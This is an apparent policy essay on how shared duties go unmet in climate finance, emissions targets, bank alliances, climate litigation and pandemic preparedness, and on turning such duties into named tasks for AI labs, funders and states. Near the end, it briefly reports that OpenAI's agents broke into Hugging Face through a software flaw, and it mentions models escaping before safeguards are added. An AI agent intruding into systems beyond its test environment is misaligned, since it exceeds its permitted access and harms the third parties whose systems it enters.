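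Even the money is hard to count. The OECD's figures mostly record commitments. In *The Climate Finance Files*, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) tried to match each commitment to later payments. For 2024, they could trace $60.4 billion in payments against $101.6 billion of reported public finance. The $41 billion gap does not prove that donors broke their promises, because they pay for most projects over several years, so $13 billion to $16 billion is probably still on its way, and four development banks don't publish project payments at all. Still, reported finance has exceeded traceable payments every year since 2020. Giving each country a share would not have solved this without a rule for when a promise counts as paid.

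### The $300 billion goal

In November 2024, governments adopted a successor goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Like the first goal, it does not specify any country's share. It is also vaguer about who has to pay, because developed countries are only "taking the lead", in the wording the OECD reports. Negotiators discussed a burden-sharing mechanism but did not adopt one. From 2028, a UN committee will report every two years on the countries' collective progress.

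The early signs for the new goal are poor. Donors have usually backed these goals by announcing several years of spending in advance, and most of those pledges ran out in 2025. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that only five countries had made new ones, with the United Kingdom the only major donor among them. Donors have pledged $11.7 billion a year in public finance for the next few years, compared with about $40 billion a year recently. Germany, France and Japan, which were major contributors to the old goal, had not said what they would contribute to the new one.

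Some donors have paid without announcing anything beforehand, so a missing pledge doesn't necessarily mean a missing payment. In 2025, Pettinotti and colleagues still thought that countries would probably be on track in 2030, mainly because development banks were increasing their climate lending. But the World Bank dropped its 45% climate finance target in 2026, as Rivera and colleagues note, which makes that forecast look optimistic. A finance minister who puts off a decision until 2030 breaks no promise, because the 2035 goal doesn't include a figure for the minister's country.

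### Targets that states choose for themselves

Governments have tried to cut emissions with both named shares and self-chosen ones. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each rich country its own binding target. The countries that stayed in the treaty met their targets for 2008 to 2012, some of them by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. But assigning a target did not ensure that a country would accept or keep it. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would withdraw when it was far from meeting its target.

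The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach, and almost every country joined. Each state writes its own target, called a *nationally determined contribution*, and submits a new one every five years. States must have a target and take measures towards it, but they aren't legally obliged to meet it. Each new target should be more ambitious than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", though each state largely judges that for itself. Governments also review their collective progress every five years. A committee looks into compliance but isn't allowed to punish anyone.

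Only 13 of the 195 parties submitted their targets for 2035 by the deadline of 10 February 2025. By October 2026, about two-thirds of countries had submitted one.

The UN Environment Programme compares these targets every year with what would be needed to limit warming. Its latest Emissions Gap Report uses a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and falls to about 1.5°C by 2100. The world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to follow that path. If every state fully met its target, the cut would be 11–15%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The gap in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, more than a quarter of the world's 2025 emissions.

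That figure would have been higher, at 25 billion tonnes, if the UN had kept comparing emissions with its previous path, which wrongly assumed that countries had started cutting in 2020. The UN summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) gives both numbers. A shared target is easy to replace with a later one when nobody in particular has missed it.

Governments agreed to pursue a limit of 1.5°C of warming, but each chooses its own target, and most of the shortfall comes from targets that are too weak. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and national plans point to 2.6°C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. If every government kept its promises, the world would avoid about 0.2°C of warming but still exceed the limit by about 1.1°C.

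The Paris Agreement may still have helped. Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and by 0.8% a year after that. But solar and wind power spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, so the agreement doesn't account for all of the slowdown.

### When players review one another's pledges

The Paris system relies on the hope that governments will do more if others are watching. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Players chose a target for their group, pledged individual contributions and then decided how much to contribute. Some groups also had a review process.

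The review raised the targets players set for their groups and the amounts they pledged individually, but it had at best a small effect on what they paid. Judging the review by the pledges alone would therefore have overstated how well it worked.

This fits Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier experiments, in which students who didn't know where the danger threshold was pledged more than they gave. A review makes it embarrassing to pledge little. But a larger pledge costs nothing until it is time to pay, and in a prisoner's dilemma each player still gains by paying little.

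Unlike these players, most governments missed the deadline for making a pledge, and the pledges they did make were too small. One likely reason is that a government's promise may become national law, and opposition parties and courts can quote it for years. That makes real pledges more believable than laboratory ones, but it gives governments a reason to promise less.

A review works even less well when pledges are hard to compare. At COP31, the UN climate summit in Turkey in November 2026, governments failed to agree on guidance about the features of national targets and postponed it to their next session (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). Another shared target was easier to agree on. About 80 countries signed up to a global target for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035 (Carbon Brief, 2026, *COP31*).

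### The rise and closure of the banking alliance

Companies made similar pledges. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with UN backing. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, and each bank set its own interim targets. At its height, the alliance had more than 140 members.

Republican state attorneys general began investigating six large American members of the alliance in 2022, and Republican politicians argued that such climate alliances broke antitrust law, which also worries the AI labs. The six largest American banks all left between December 2024 and January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office. Large Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April 2025, the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement to align their lending with 1.5°C of warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The alliance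 closed in October 2025.

Kuran's account of how people come to speak up also applies to how banks left the alliance. A bank unwilling to leave first may have been willing to leave tenth, since each departure made membership look more unusual. Leaving carried no penalty, so the alliance could keep a bank only as long as the bank found membership useful.

Political pressure explains the closure, but the pledges seem to have had little effect even before that. *Business as Usual* (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, used official records of bank lending in 19 European countries. Banks with climate commitments reduced their lending to the high-emission sectors they had promised to clean up, but banks without commitments reduced theirs about as much. The study could rule out that the commitments had cut lending to firms in those sectors by more than 2.6%. Firms were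 also no more likely to set climate targets after their bank had made a commitment, so there was no sign that the banks were persuading their borrowers instead. The banks did benefit from higher ESG ratings.

The comparison could miss an effect if the committed banks had influenced the others, since both groups would then have changed together. An earlier study by Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró, *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (2021), was more encouraging. It found that high-emission companies received less credit after their banks made climate commitments, but it found no clear sign that those companies then became cleaner. The more recent study has better data for judging the European members because it covers ordinary loans as well as the large ones that several banks make together.

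### "Our share is too small to matter"

A state that wants to do less than others can point out that its own emissions hardly affect the climate. The Dutch government lowered its goal for 2020 from a 30% cut in emissions to about 20%, and Urgenda, an environmental group, sued it for doing too little. In court, the government argued, among other things, that the Netherlands produced only about 0.5% of the world's emissions.

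In December 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected this defence and upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It held that each country is responsible for its own part, because every tonne adds to the warming. It reasoned that courts had to reject the argument about small shares to hold each country to account, because otherwise any country could escape its responsibility by pointing to the others.

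The court also had to decide how much the Netherlands should cut its emissions. Climate scientists had concluded that developed countries as a group needed to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020. The government objected that this range didn't bind any single country in the group, but the court replied that the government had failed to explain why the Netherlands should do less than the group's minimum. This shifted the burden of proof to the country, which would have to justify doing less than that minimum even if no one had agreed on its share.

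*Urgenda* is compatible with Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about the Sunday driver, which excuses individuals but not governments.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, extended the point to all states in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It concluded unanimously that states have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the climate, so a state that leaves the Paris Agreement still has this duty. Each state must use the means it has and act with *due diligence*, roughly the care that a responsible government would take given what scientists know and what it is able to do, so richer states have to do more.

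The court also limited the freedom that the Paris Agreement seems to give states to choose their own targets. A target must reflect the state's highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to the 1.5°C goal, and the state must make a real effort to achieve it. A state that breaches these duties may have to stop the harmful conduct and pay compensation, if someone can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage. An injured state can bring a claim against one polluter without suing the others.

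A state must do its part whether or not others do theirs. *Urgenda* set the Netherlands a percentage and a deadline for cutting emissions, while the international opinion sets a standard of effort with no numerical target for any country.

The Dutch government did change its conduct. It closed a coal power station in Amsterdam years ahead of schedule, and emissions in 2020 were about 25% below their 1990 level, just enough to comply with the order. The pandemic and a mild winter helped lower emissions, so the country might well have missed the target in a normal year.

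Judges have had less success elsewhere. In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a group of older Swiss women who complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. It too rejected the argument that one country's efforts are too small to matter. Within about two months, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

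The international opinion isn't binding and has had little visible effect on governments so far. The United States still left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reported that the UN expected the withdrawal, together with American policies favouring fossil fuels, to raise warming. The opinion may have more influence through national courts, which can cite it when ruling on a particular government's target, but such cases take years.

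### Fewer actors and less time

The Paris Agreement has nearly 200 parties, while only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. A group that small should find it much easier to agree on who does what. Each frontier lab also has a large share of the problem, closer to the United States' share of climate finance than to the Netherlands' share of global emissions.

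But a small group suffers more when one member refuses to take part. Japan, Germany and France could make up for most of the American shortfall because their money buys as much as American money does, but extra care at one AI lab often can't make up for carelessness at another.

Climate negotiators can also set shares in dollars or tonnes, but AI labs have no agreed unit of restraint. Anthropic's six-week training delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to the AI Futures Project, so a lab could honestly claim credit for either figure. Anyone assigning the labs comparable shares of a slowdown will first have to decide which measure to use.

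The largest difference between climate pledges and promises about AI is speed. Rich countries had 11 years to reach $100 billion, and data on each country's contribution comes out at least 17 months after the year ends. *Urgenda* took four and a half years from first judgment to last. New generations of AI models arrive months apart, so a lab that broke its promise could have replaced the model several times before anyone noticed in a review on the Paris timetable. A safeguard is also of little use if it is added after the model it was meant to contain has escaped, whereas climate money that arrives two years late can still pay for a sea wall. Promises about AI therefore need deadlines in weeks or months, and somebody inside the lab who can check them as they fall due.

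## Pandemic preparedness: repeated warnings and unassigned duties

A new virus can cross the world within weeks, so governments have to prepare for it before they know it exists. After both the flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, experts reviewed what had gone wrong and advised governments on how to prepare. Governments accepted much of this advice, but most countries were still unprepared when COVID-19 arrived.

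### What the Ebola reviews asked for

Ebola killed about 11,000 people in West Africa, and by December 2016 experts had published more than 40 reviews of the response. In January 2017, Moon, Leigh and colleagues, in *Post-Ebola reforms*, compared seven of the most important. The reviews largely agreed on what should change, so governments couldn't blame their inaction on conflicting advice. Progress varied a great deal between tasks:

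| What the reviews wanted | Who had to act | Progress by January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency programme at the World Health Organization (WHO) | WHO | Running, and already leading responses to outbreaks |
| Outside assessments of each country's defences | Every country | 34 countries assessed and 31 more scheduled |
| More guaranteed income for WHO | Member states together | Governments had declined to raise their fees by 5% |
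| A permanent check on whether governments followed through | Nobody in particular | None |

WHO also set up an emergency fund with a target of $100 million, but had received only $31.5 million.

The task that belonged to a single organisation went best, as we would expect if unassigned duties were the problem. But WHO had not adopted a new transparency policy, although it could have. Having a clear owner seems to have helped with some tasks without guaranteeing that any would be done.

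No one was clearly responsible for funding preparedness in poorer countries. Moon and colleagues cite an estimate that adequate defences worldwide would cost $3.4 billion a year, while pandemics cost between $60 billion and $570 billion a year on average. Even at the lowest estimate of losses, preventing 6% of them would cover the spending.

It might have been worthwhile for one country to pay the full cost. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so its share of the lowest loss estimate would be roughly $15 billion a year. By Olson's reasoning, it would gain from paying the full $3.4 billion if that prevented at least 23% of the losses. Nobody knows whether it would, and foreign funding can't ensure that another government runs its laboratories well. Still, preparedness was closer to something one rich country could fund alone than to something that needed every country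 to contribute.

The United States announced a one-time commitment of $1 billion for 31 countries, and South Korea announced one of $100 million for 13. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, promised to help 76 countries, but nobody had a system for tracking what was spent.

### A warning with deadlines

WHO and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in May 2018. In September 2019, about three months before the first reports of COVID-19, the Board's *A World at Risk* warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people. It also found that governments had carried out many earlier recommendations poorly or not at all. The G7 had repeated its promise to 76 countries at four meetings, but its members had not monitored the results.

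The board listed seven actions, and for each it named who should act and what should have happened by September 2020. Heads of government were to set aside money every year and appoint a national coordinator. The G7, G20 and other groups were to monitor whether they kept their own promises. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were to include preparedness in their assessments of countries' economies.

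This was more exact than most appeals, but the board could not make anyone comply, and "heads of government in every country" is a very large group. States were bound only by their existing duties under the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on outbreaks. By July 2019, 102 countries had let outsiders assess their preparedness, but only 59 had written a national plan and 51 had worked out what theirs would cost.

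The board also noticed that governments often chose who would lead the response only after an outbreak had begun, or changed the leader partway through, which delayed decisions. Responsibility can therefore be diffused within a country too, when several ministries can each assume that another is in charge.

COVID-19 arrived well before the September 2020 deadline, so no one can know how many of the seven actions governments would otherwise have completed.

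### What the leaders promised in 2021

On 30 March 2021, the leaders of 24 countries joined the president of the European Council and the head of WHO in a newspaper article calling for a pandemic treaty. *COVID-19 shows why united action is needed* (Michel and Ghebreyesus, 2021) argued that no single government or agency could address the threat alone. Boris Johnson, Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron signed it, but the leaders of the United States and China did not.

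The article asked "nations" to work together towards a treaty, which was reasonable because a treaty needs many countries. But the signatories also wrote that they were "committed to ensuring universal and equitable access" to vaccines. Several of them led governments that had already bought far more vaccine than they needed, so they could have begun acting on this commitment immediately. The article didn't say how many doses any of them would give, or when.

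Six weeks later, the Independent Panel, which WHO's members had requested, published *COVID-19* (2021). The report called on rich countries with enough vaccine on order to provide at least one billion doses to 92 poorer countries by 1 September 2021, and more than two billion by mid-2022. It also asked the G7 to pay 60% ($11.4 billion) of the $19 billion needed that year for vaccines, tests and treatments.

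The panel did not divide the doses or the G7's payment among individual countries, although it recommended that future costs be shared using a formula based on ability to pay. A finance minister could agree with the total and still think another country should provide most of it, as happened with climate finance.

The Independent Panel's *Losing time* (2021) reported in November that the poorest countries had received a quarter of the billion doses, more than two months after the Panel's deadline. The following May, the Panel's *Transforming or tinkering* (2022) found that attention to the pandemic was flagging.

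Rich countries had promised more than the billion doses the panel asked for. In October 2021 the People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, reported that rich countries had delivered 261 million of the roughly 1.8 billion doses promised, or 14%. The United Kingdom had delivered 9.6 million of the 100 million it had promised.

Many of these pledges weren't due until 2022, so the figures don't show that governments had broken them. But a vaccine helps most when people get it before the virus arrives, so doses due a year later can come too late for many of the people they were meant for, even if governments deliver all of them.

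### How advance purchases created a queue

When the panel reported in May 2021, rich countries had ordered enough vaccine to cover their populations more than twice over, mostly through direct deals with manufacturers. In the poorest countries, fewer than 1% of people had received a first dose.

Ordering too much was sensible for each buyer. In 2020, nobody knew which vaccines would work, so governments ordered several. Their money also helped companies expand production before regulators had approved any vaccines, which probably brought them to everybody sooner.

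But factories could make only a limited number of doses each month, and the contracts determined who got them first. Suppose a factory makes 10 million doses a month, and a country of 30 million people, who need one dose each, orders 60 million. The next country in the queue waits six months, although the first has enough after three. The first country can shorten the wait by giving up its place once it has enough doses for its own people. If it keeps the surplus in case it needs boosters, and donates it later, the second country still loses those three months.

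COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, was supposed to give poorer countries early access to them. The panel blamed COVAX's difficulties on a shortage of money and on governments that put their own populations first. Rich countries did this, but so did India, where COVAX's main supplier made its vaccine. India held back exports for much of 2021 while it fought a severe wave of infections.

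Sharing vaccine doses looks like a prisoner's dilemma. A government that shared early while others hoarded would have left its own voters at greater risk without doing much to end the pandemic. Leaders said that "nobody is safe until everyone is safe," which implied that sharing served each country's interest, but their governments' orders suggest they thought their own people would be much safer with the doses at home.

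### The treaty they asked for

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states make decisions, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding. What it binds a state to do is often hard to pin down:

- **Prevention:** Each state must "progressively strengthen" its prevention and surveillance, taking its own capacities and circumstances into account. A state that improves slowly can say it is complying.
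- **Technology:** States must promote or encourage the transfer of technology for making vaccines and other products, but only "as mutually agreed". A company that refuses to share its methods puts nobody in breach.
- **Money:** States must strengthen lasting and predictable financing "to the extent feasible". Each government largely decides what is feasible.

These phrases helped countries with very different means agree on one text, and a strict duty to spend a fixed sum would probably have kept many of them out. But the phrases also make it hard to show that a particular state has failed to meet its obligations.

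The agreement is much more exact about vaccines. In a pandemic, each manufacturer that takes part in a new sharing system would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines as they are produced. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. This would reserve a share for poorer countries before anyone knew how large demand would be. The agreement also assigns the duty to particular companies under signed contracts, which the appeals of 2021 never did.

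Governments haven't finished that part of the agreement. An annex must set out how countries share dangerous pathogens and what they get in return. According to the Pan American Health Organization, the agreement opens for signature only after governments adopt the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Eighteen months after the vote, the treaty therefore doesn't yet bind any country.

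Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025 and missed their target of May 2026. In June, Brazil's President Lula and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, published an open letter telling other leaders that "it lies within your hands to help fulfil it" (Global Issues, *WHO and Brazil urge world leaders to finalise Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). In the autumn, heads of state and government used a UN declaration to call for the talks to conclude. They were in effect appealing to negotiators who take instructions from their own governments.

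Poorer countries' fear that they will hand over samples and then wait for vaccines again explains the delay better than a lack of concern does. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the September round wanted binding contracts with manufacturers. African countries have proposed keeping samples and data under national or regional control and releasing them only to manufacturers that have signed a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

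Some argue that manufacturers can get genetic sequences elsewhere, which would weaken poorer countries' bargaining position. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports Pakistan's reply on behalf of its region, that finding a sequence somewhere isn't the same as timely and lawful access. Pakistan added that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". This is an assurance problem, since after 2021 poorer countries have good reason to want more than a promise that they will get something in return.

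Some delegations also saw no reason to hurry. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that the September round ended calmly and without consensus. After another two weeks of talks in November, governments again committed to finishing, this time in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

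The record on funding is mixed. In May 2025, governments agreed to raise their fees to WHO by 20%, ten years after refusing a 5% rise. A formula based mainly on national income sets each member's fee, so every government knows what it owes. The United States, for years the largest contributor, still left WHO in January 2026. Voluntary money has been harder to raise. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts to help poorer countries prepare, asked donors for $2 billion in 2024 and had pledges for about half by that October.

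### The duty to report within 24 hours

The International Health Regulations contain a much more definite duty. When a country learns of a possible threat, its officials assess whether the event could seriously harm public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

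Each country has a designated office for this, usually in its health ministry. The regulations specify who must act, what they must do and by when, but include no penalty for failing to do it.

It is hard to calculate how often countries meet the deadline, because the 24 hours start only when a government finishes its own assessment, and an official who wants more time can keep assessing. But according to all seven Ebola reviews, poor compliance with the regulations, including slow reporting, contributed to the slow response.

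WHO learned of the pneumonia cluster in Wuhan, later identified as COVID-19, from public sources on 31 December 2019. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, though the International Health Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. *Analysing the COVID-19 Make it the Last Pandemic Report*, from Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, describes marked delays in China's reporting and criticises the Independent Panel for not seeking to hold the Chinese government accountable. It also objects that the panel's recommendations lacked any means of enforcement.

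The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board thought that countries were detecting outbreaks much sooner by 2019, and gave the 2018 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example. But better laboratories and training could explain the earlier detection as easily as the legal duty could.

Countries also have a strong reason to keep outbreaks quiet, because they can suffer for reporting them. During the Ebola epidemic, many governments and companies restricted trade and travel without a good scientific reason. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 promptly in November 2021, and within days other countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Anyone who wants AI labs to report their own incidents will have to deal with the same problem.

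Rewarding countries for reporting outbreaks could help, as could penalizing them for staying silent. The Ebola reviews called for countries that reported an outbreak to receive money and practical help quickly. The World Bank set up an insurance scheme partly for this purpose, but it paid nothing for COVID-19 until late April 2020, when the virus had reached almost every country. A government deciding whether to report its first cases therefore had little reason to count on the scheme.

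The duty is useful even without a penalty, because WHO knows which office to ask and can ask before a government volunteers anything. Critics can also compare China's reply with a deadline that China had accepted. Nobody can make a similar complaint about the billion doses, because no country had agreed to provide a particular number. But the duty doesn't make reporting early worth the trade a country loses by doing so.

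### Are the benefits just too distant?

A simpler explanation for this neglect is that preparation costs money now, while nobody can see the pandemics it prevents. Both the monitoring board and the Independent Panel describe a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments act during an outbreak and lose interest once it fades.

Voters may encourage governments to neglect preparation. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) studied American spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A politician seeking re-election would therefore gain more from funding relief than from funding preparation, whether or not a specific person or office has the duty to prepare.

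The regulations support this explanation too. They require each country to build the ability to detect and respond to outbreaks, so the duty-holder is clear. By 2018, more than a decade after governments adopted the current version, only a third of countries had built it. Poorer countries often lacked the money, but the monitoring board also found that most countries, whatever their income, failed to give preparedness consistent attention. Naming a duty-holder seems to work much less well when the job is expensive and takes years than when it takes only a phone call.

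In 2021, rich countries vaccinated their own people quickly and supplied other countries slowly. The remoteness of the threat can't explain this, because the danger was constantly in the news, governments were spending enormous sums on it, and voters could see the benefits of vaccination. Supply to other countries was slow because most of the benefits of a donated dose went to people who couldn't vote in the donor country, and because countries hadn't agreed on what share each should provide.

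South Korea shows that a government can prepare for outbreaks when its own people have recently suffered one. It had a serious outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in 2015, and it contained a second potential outbreak in 2018. Its citizens both remembered the disease and would benefit from the preparation, so it's unclear from this case whether the memory or the benefit mattered more.

Making a named person responsible can also make neglect easier to see. If a national coordinator has to run a public drill every year, people can see failures before a pandemic starts, while there is still time to fix them. By 2019, 103 countries had held such exercises, but there was still no system for repeating the outside assessments, so a country's defences could decline after a good result without anybody noticing.

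## How to turn a shared duty into a named one

Before a lab releases an AI model, one team trains it, another tests it and an executive chooses the release date. If the model then causes harm, each can truthfully say that the harm also depended on the others. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the *problem of many hands*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the result.

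Thompson preferred to ask what each official had personally caused and whether they had acted willingly. He thought the two common alternatives, holding the person at the top responsible for everything and holding the whole organisation responsible, distorted the idea of responsibility. Officials can still offer excuses, such as that they didn't know or that somebody else would have done the same, but other people can then check whether those excuses are valid.

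Suppose a lab releases a model with a dangerous flaw after an executive cut the testing from six weeks to two and the testers overlooked a warning. The executive is responsible for the short schedule, and the testers are responsible for overlooking the warning. The philosophers Braham and van Hees call this *fragmented* responsibility, because different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. But if two competent teams each had good reason to believe the other was testing for the flaw, perhaps nobody is responsible for the missing test. Braham and van Hees call this a *responsibility void*. A lab can easily prevent such a void by writing down beforehand which team will run the test.

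Assigning a duty in advance is easier than assigning blame afterwards, because nobody has to reconstruct who knew what. But whoever gets the duty will want to know why it falls on them rather than someone else.

### Four grounds for choosing who must act

David Miller, a political philosopher, examined how to identify who has a special obligation to put a bad situation right in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001). He called this obligation *remedial responsibility*. For AI, the main candidates are the party that caused the danger, the one that profits from it, the one best able to prevent it and the one whose role includes the task.

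Making whoever caused the danger deal with it discourages carelessness. In *Distributing States' Duties*, Collins (2016) imagines five teenage friends who do odd jobs for money. One of them, Tim, is chatting on the stairs when he drops a bookcase and breaks a child's foot. If the five split the medical bill equally, Dawn, who watched her footing, pays as much as Tim, and Tim has less reason to be careful next time. AI labs that paid equal amounts into a fund for damage would create the same problem.

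A party that profits from a danger, including investors and chip makers, can owe something even if it did nothing wrong. But Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, considers it nearly impossible to determine how much any participant contributes to a complex economic system or gains from it. Iwaki was writing about world poverty, and there are far fewer frontier labs than rich people, but nobody could say what fraction of a chip maker's profit comes from making AI more dangerous.

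It is usually easier to establish what each party can do. But Miller noticed that the person "best able" to help could be the most effective rescuer or the one who would suffer least. These may be different people, since the strongest swimmer on a beach may be terrified of the water. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, replies that fear affects someone's ability only if it makes the rescue more likely to fail. Two equally good swimmers therefore have the same duty, even if one of them will ruin their work clothes. Collins suggests that the burden of helping may weaken a duty based on ability more than one based on blame. On that view, expense is a better excuse for a foundation that merely has money than for a lab that carelessly created the danger.

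A role is often the clearest ground for assigning a duty to a particular person. Bauhn (2011), in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue*, points out that a lifeguard employed at a pond has a duty to a drowning child that a passer-by doesn't have while the lifeguard is there. Because the lifeguard took the job in advance, nobody has to argue about who should act while the child is in the water. For many tasks in AI, nobody yet holds such a role.

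Miller let several grounds for assigning responsibility count at once. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, objected that states which caused suffering elsewhere could then avoid having to remedy it, and that no international body would make the chosen state act. The party best able to help could act immediately and then bill whoever caused the harm, which would address the first objection. Enforcement would still be a problem, whichever of the four grounds is used.

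In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Iris Marion Young argued that looking for a guilty party misses much of what keeps an injustice going. Her example was clothing made in sweatshops. An order from the American retailer J.C. Penney could pass through an importer, a Philippine exporter, a contractor and several factories before it reached people sewing at home, and the factory owners could say that competition left them little choice. On Young's *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to such a system shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame, and can meet that responsibility only by acting with others. She kept the ordinary *liability model* for people such as a manager who breaks labour law, but held that finding the manager guilty does not absolve the others who contribute to the system.

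Young also had a practical reason. People who feel accused tend to look for someone else to accuse, and in a complicated system they can always find a plausible candidate. The exchanges between the labs and the White House in September went much this way. But when everyone who buys a shirt shares a responsibility, each person can easily leave it to the others. Young admitted that she hadn't yet explained how to divide it, and in a longer version published in 2006 she proposed considering each party's power, privilege, interest and ability to act with others. Those considerations narrow down who should act but don't identify a specific party. Her model fits AI's customers and investors better than its labs. Many of the factory owners she described were barely solvent and had little power over the system, whereas a frontier lab decides what it trains next.

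### When the grounds pick different parties

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, somebody had to stop the same thing from happening to other companies. The four grounds pick out different parties:

| Ground | Whom it picks out |
|---|---|
| **Caused the danger** | OpenAI |
| **Profits from it** | OpenAI and its investors |
| **Best able to prevent more harm** | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion first, and whoever could fix the software flaw the agents had used |
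| **Holds the role** | The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose work includes warning companies about flaws |

It makes more sense to divide the response into tasks than to give one party the whole duty. Hugging Face could raise the alarm, the software's maintainers could fix the flaw, the agency could make sure other companies heard about it, and OpenAI could pay and repair its own test environment. If only the party that caused the danger had a duty to warn others, the warning would have had to wait until OpenAI realised what had happened, and if the duty fell only on the most able party, the victim would have had to do the work and pay for it.

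Collins gives a similar answer for a team of mountaineers with an injured member. If the injury is serious, the strongest teammate should help him down, in case he needs carrying. If it is minor, his closest friend may be the right person to help, and if a teammate caused it, that teammate may owe him the help.

Collins proposes dividing the cost among the grounds for responsibility according to their importance, then dividing each portion among the parties. Suppose that causing a danger counts twice as much as being able to pay, and that one lab caused 90% of the damage and has half of the available money. Its share is two-thirds of 90% plus one-third of 50%, or about 77%. Labs would certainly dispute the weights, but each would have a specific share assigned to it.

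### Six questions for any proposed duty

Choosing the right party achieves little if the duty is too vague for anyone to tell whether they have met it. A proposed duty should answer six questions:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. What triggers the duty?
4. By when must they do it?
5. Who checks?
6. What follows if they fail?

The 24-hour rule for reporting outbreaks to the World Health Organization answers the first four questions well but is weak on the last two.

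The "Pacing the Frontier" letter does much worse. Its one request is that "the U.S. government support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing AI. The signatories named no official or agency, set no trigger or deadline, gave nobody the job of checking, and attached no consequence to failure. "Support" could mean anything from negotiating a treaty to sending one official to a conference on how to verify a pause, so the government could do very little and still fairly claim to have done what they asked.

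The vagueness helped win signatures from people who disagreed, as the statements thezvi collected show. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposed stopping. Both could ask for tools, but would probably have disagreed about what should trigger using them.

That excuses the joint text but not the signatories who run organizations. Amodei signed as the head of Anthropic and could have added a promise about the company without getting more than a thousand other people to agree.

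### The same request as three duties

The example duties below turn the letter's request into tasks for a lab, a funder and a state. The sums and deadlines are invented, and nobody has proposed or accepted these duties.

| | Illustration: a lab | Illustration: a funder | Illustration: a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | The lab's chief executive | The president of a foundation | The US secretary of commerce |
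| **What** | Let outside testers try out, on the lab's own computers, a method of confirming that a training run has stopped | Pay $20 million to a team that is developing such methods | Publish a draft standard for confirming a pause and invite other governments to test it |
| **Trigger** | A written request from the testers | An outside panel approves the team's plan | The method works at two labs |
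| **By when** | 30 days after the request | 14 days after the approval | 90 days after the second success, and by 1 December 2027 in any case |
| **Who checks** | The testers, who publish whether they got access | The foundation's auditor | The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress |
| **If they fail** | The lab postpones its next major release until the testers have finished | A trustee who already holds the money pays the team | The secretary explains the failure to Congress in public, and Britain's AI Security Institute takes over the draft |

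The lab gets its task because it creates the danger and controls the computers, the foundation because it has the money, and the secretary because the role includes technical standards. None of the duties requires competitors to agree with one another, so they should raise few antitrust problems.

The state's duty needs a fixed final date because its trigger depends on the labs. Without one, labs that never let the testers in could also keep the government from ever having to act. The lab's penalty is the weakest entry because the lab would have to impose it on itself. A contract that let the testers sue would be stronger, and a law would be stronger still.

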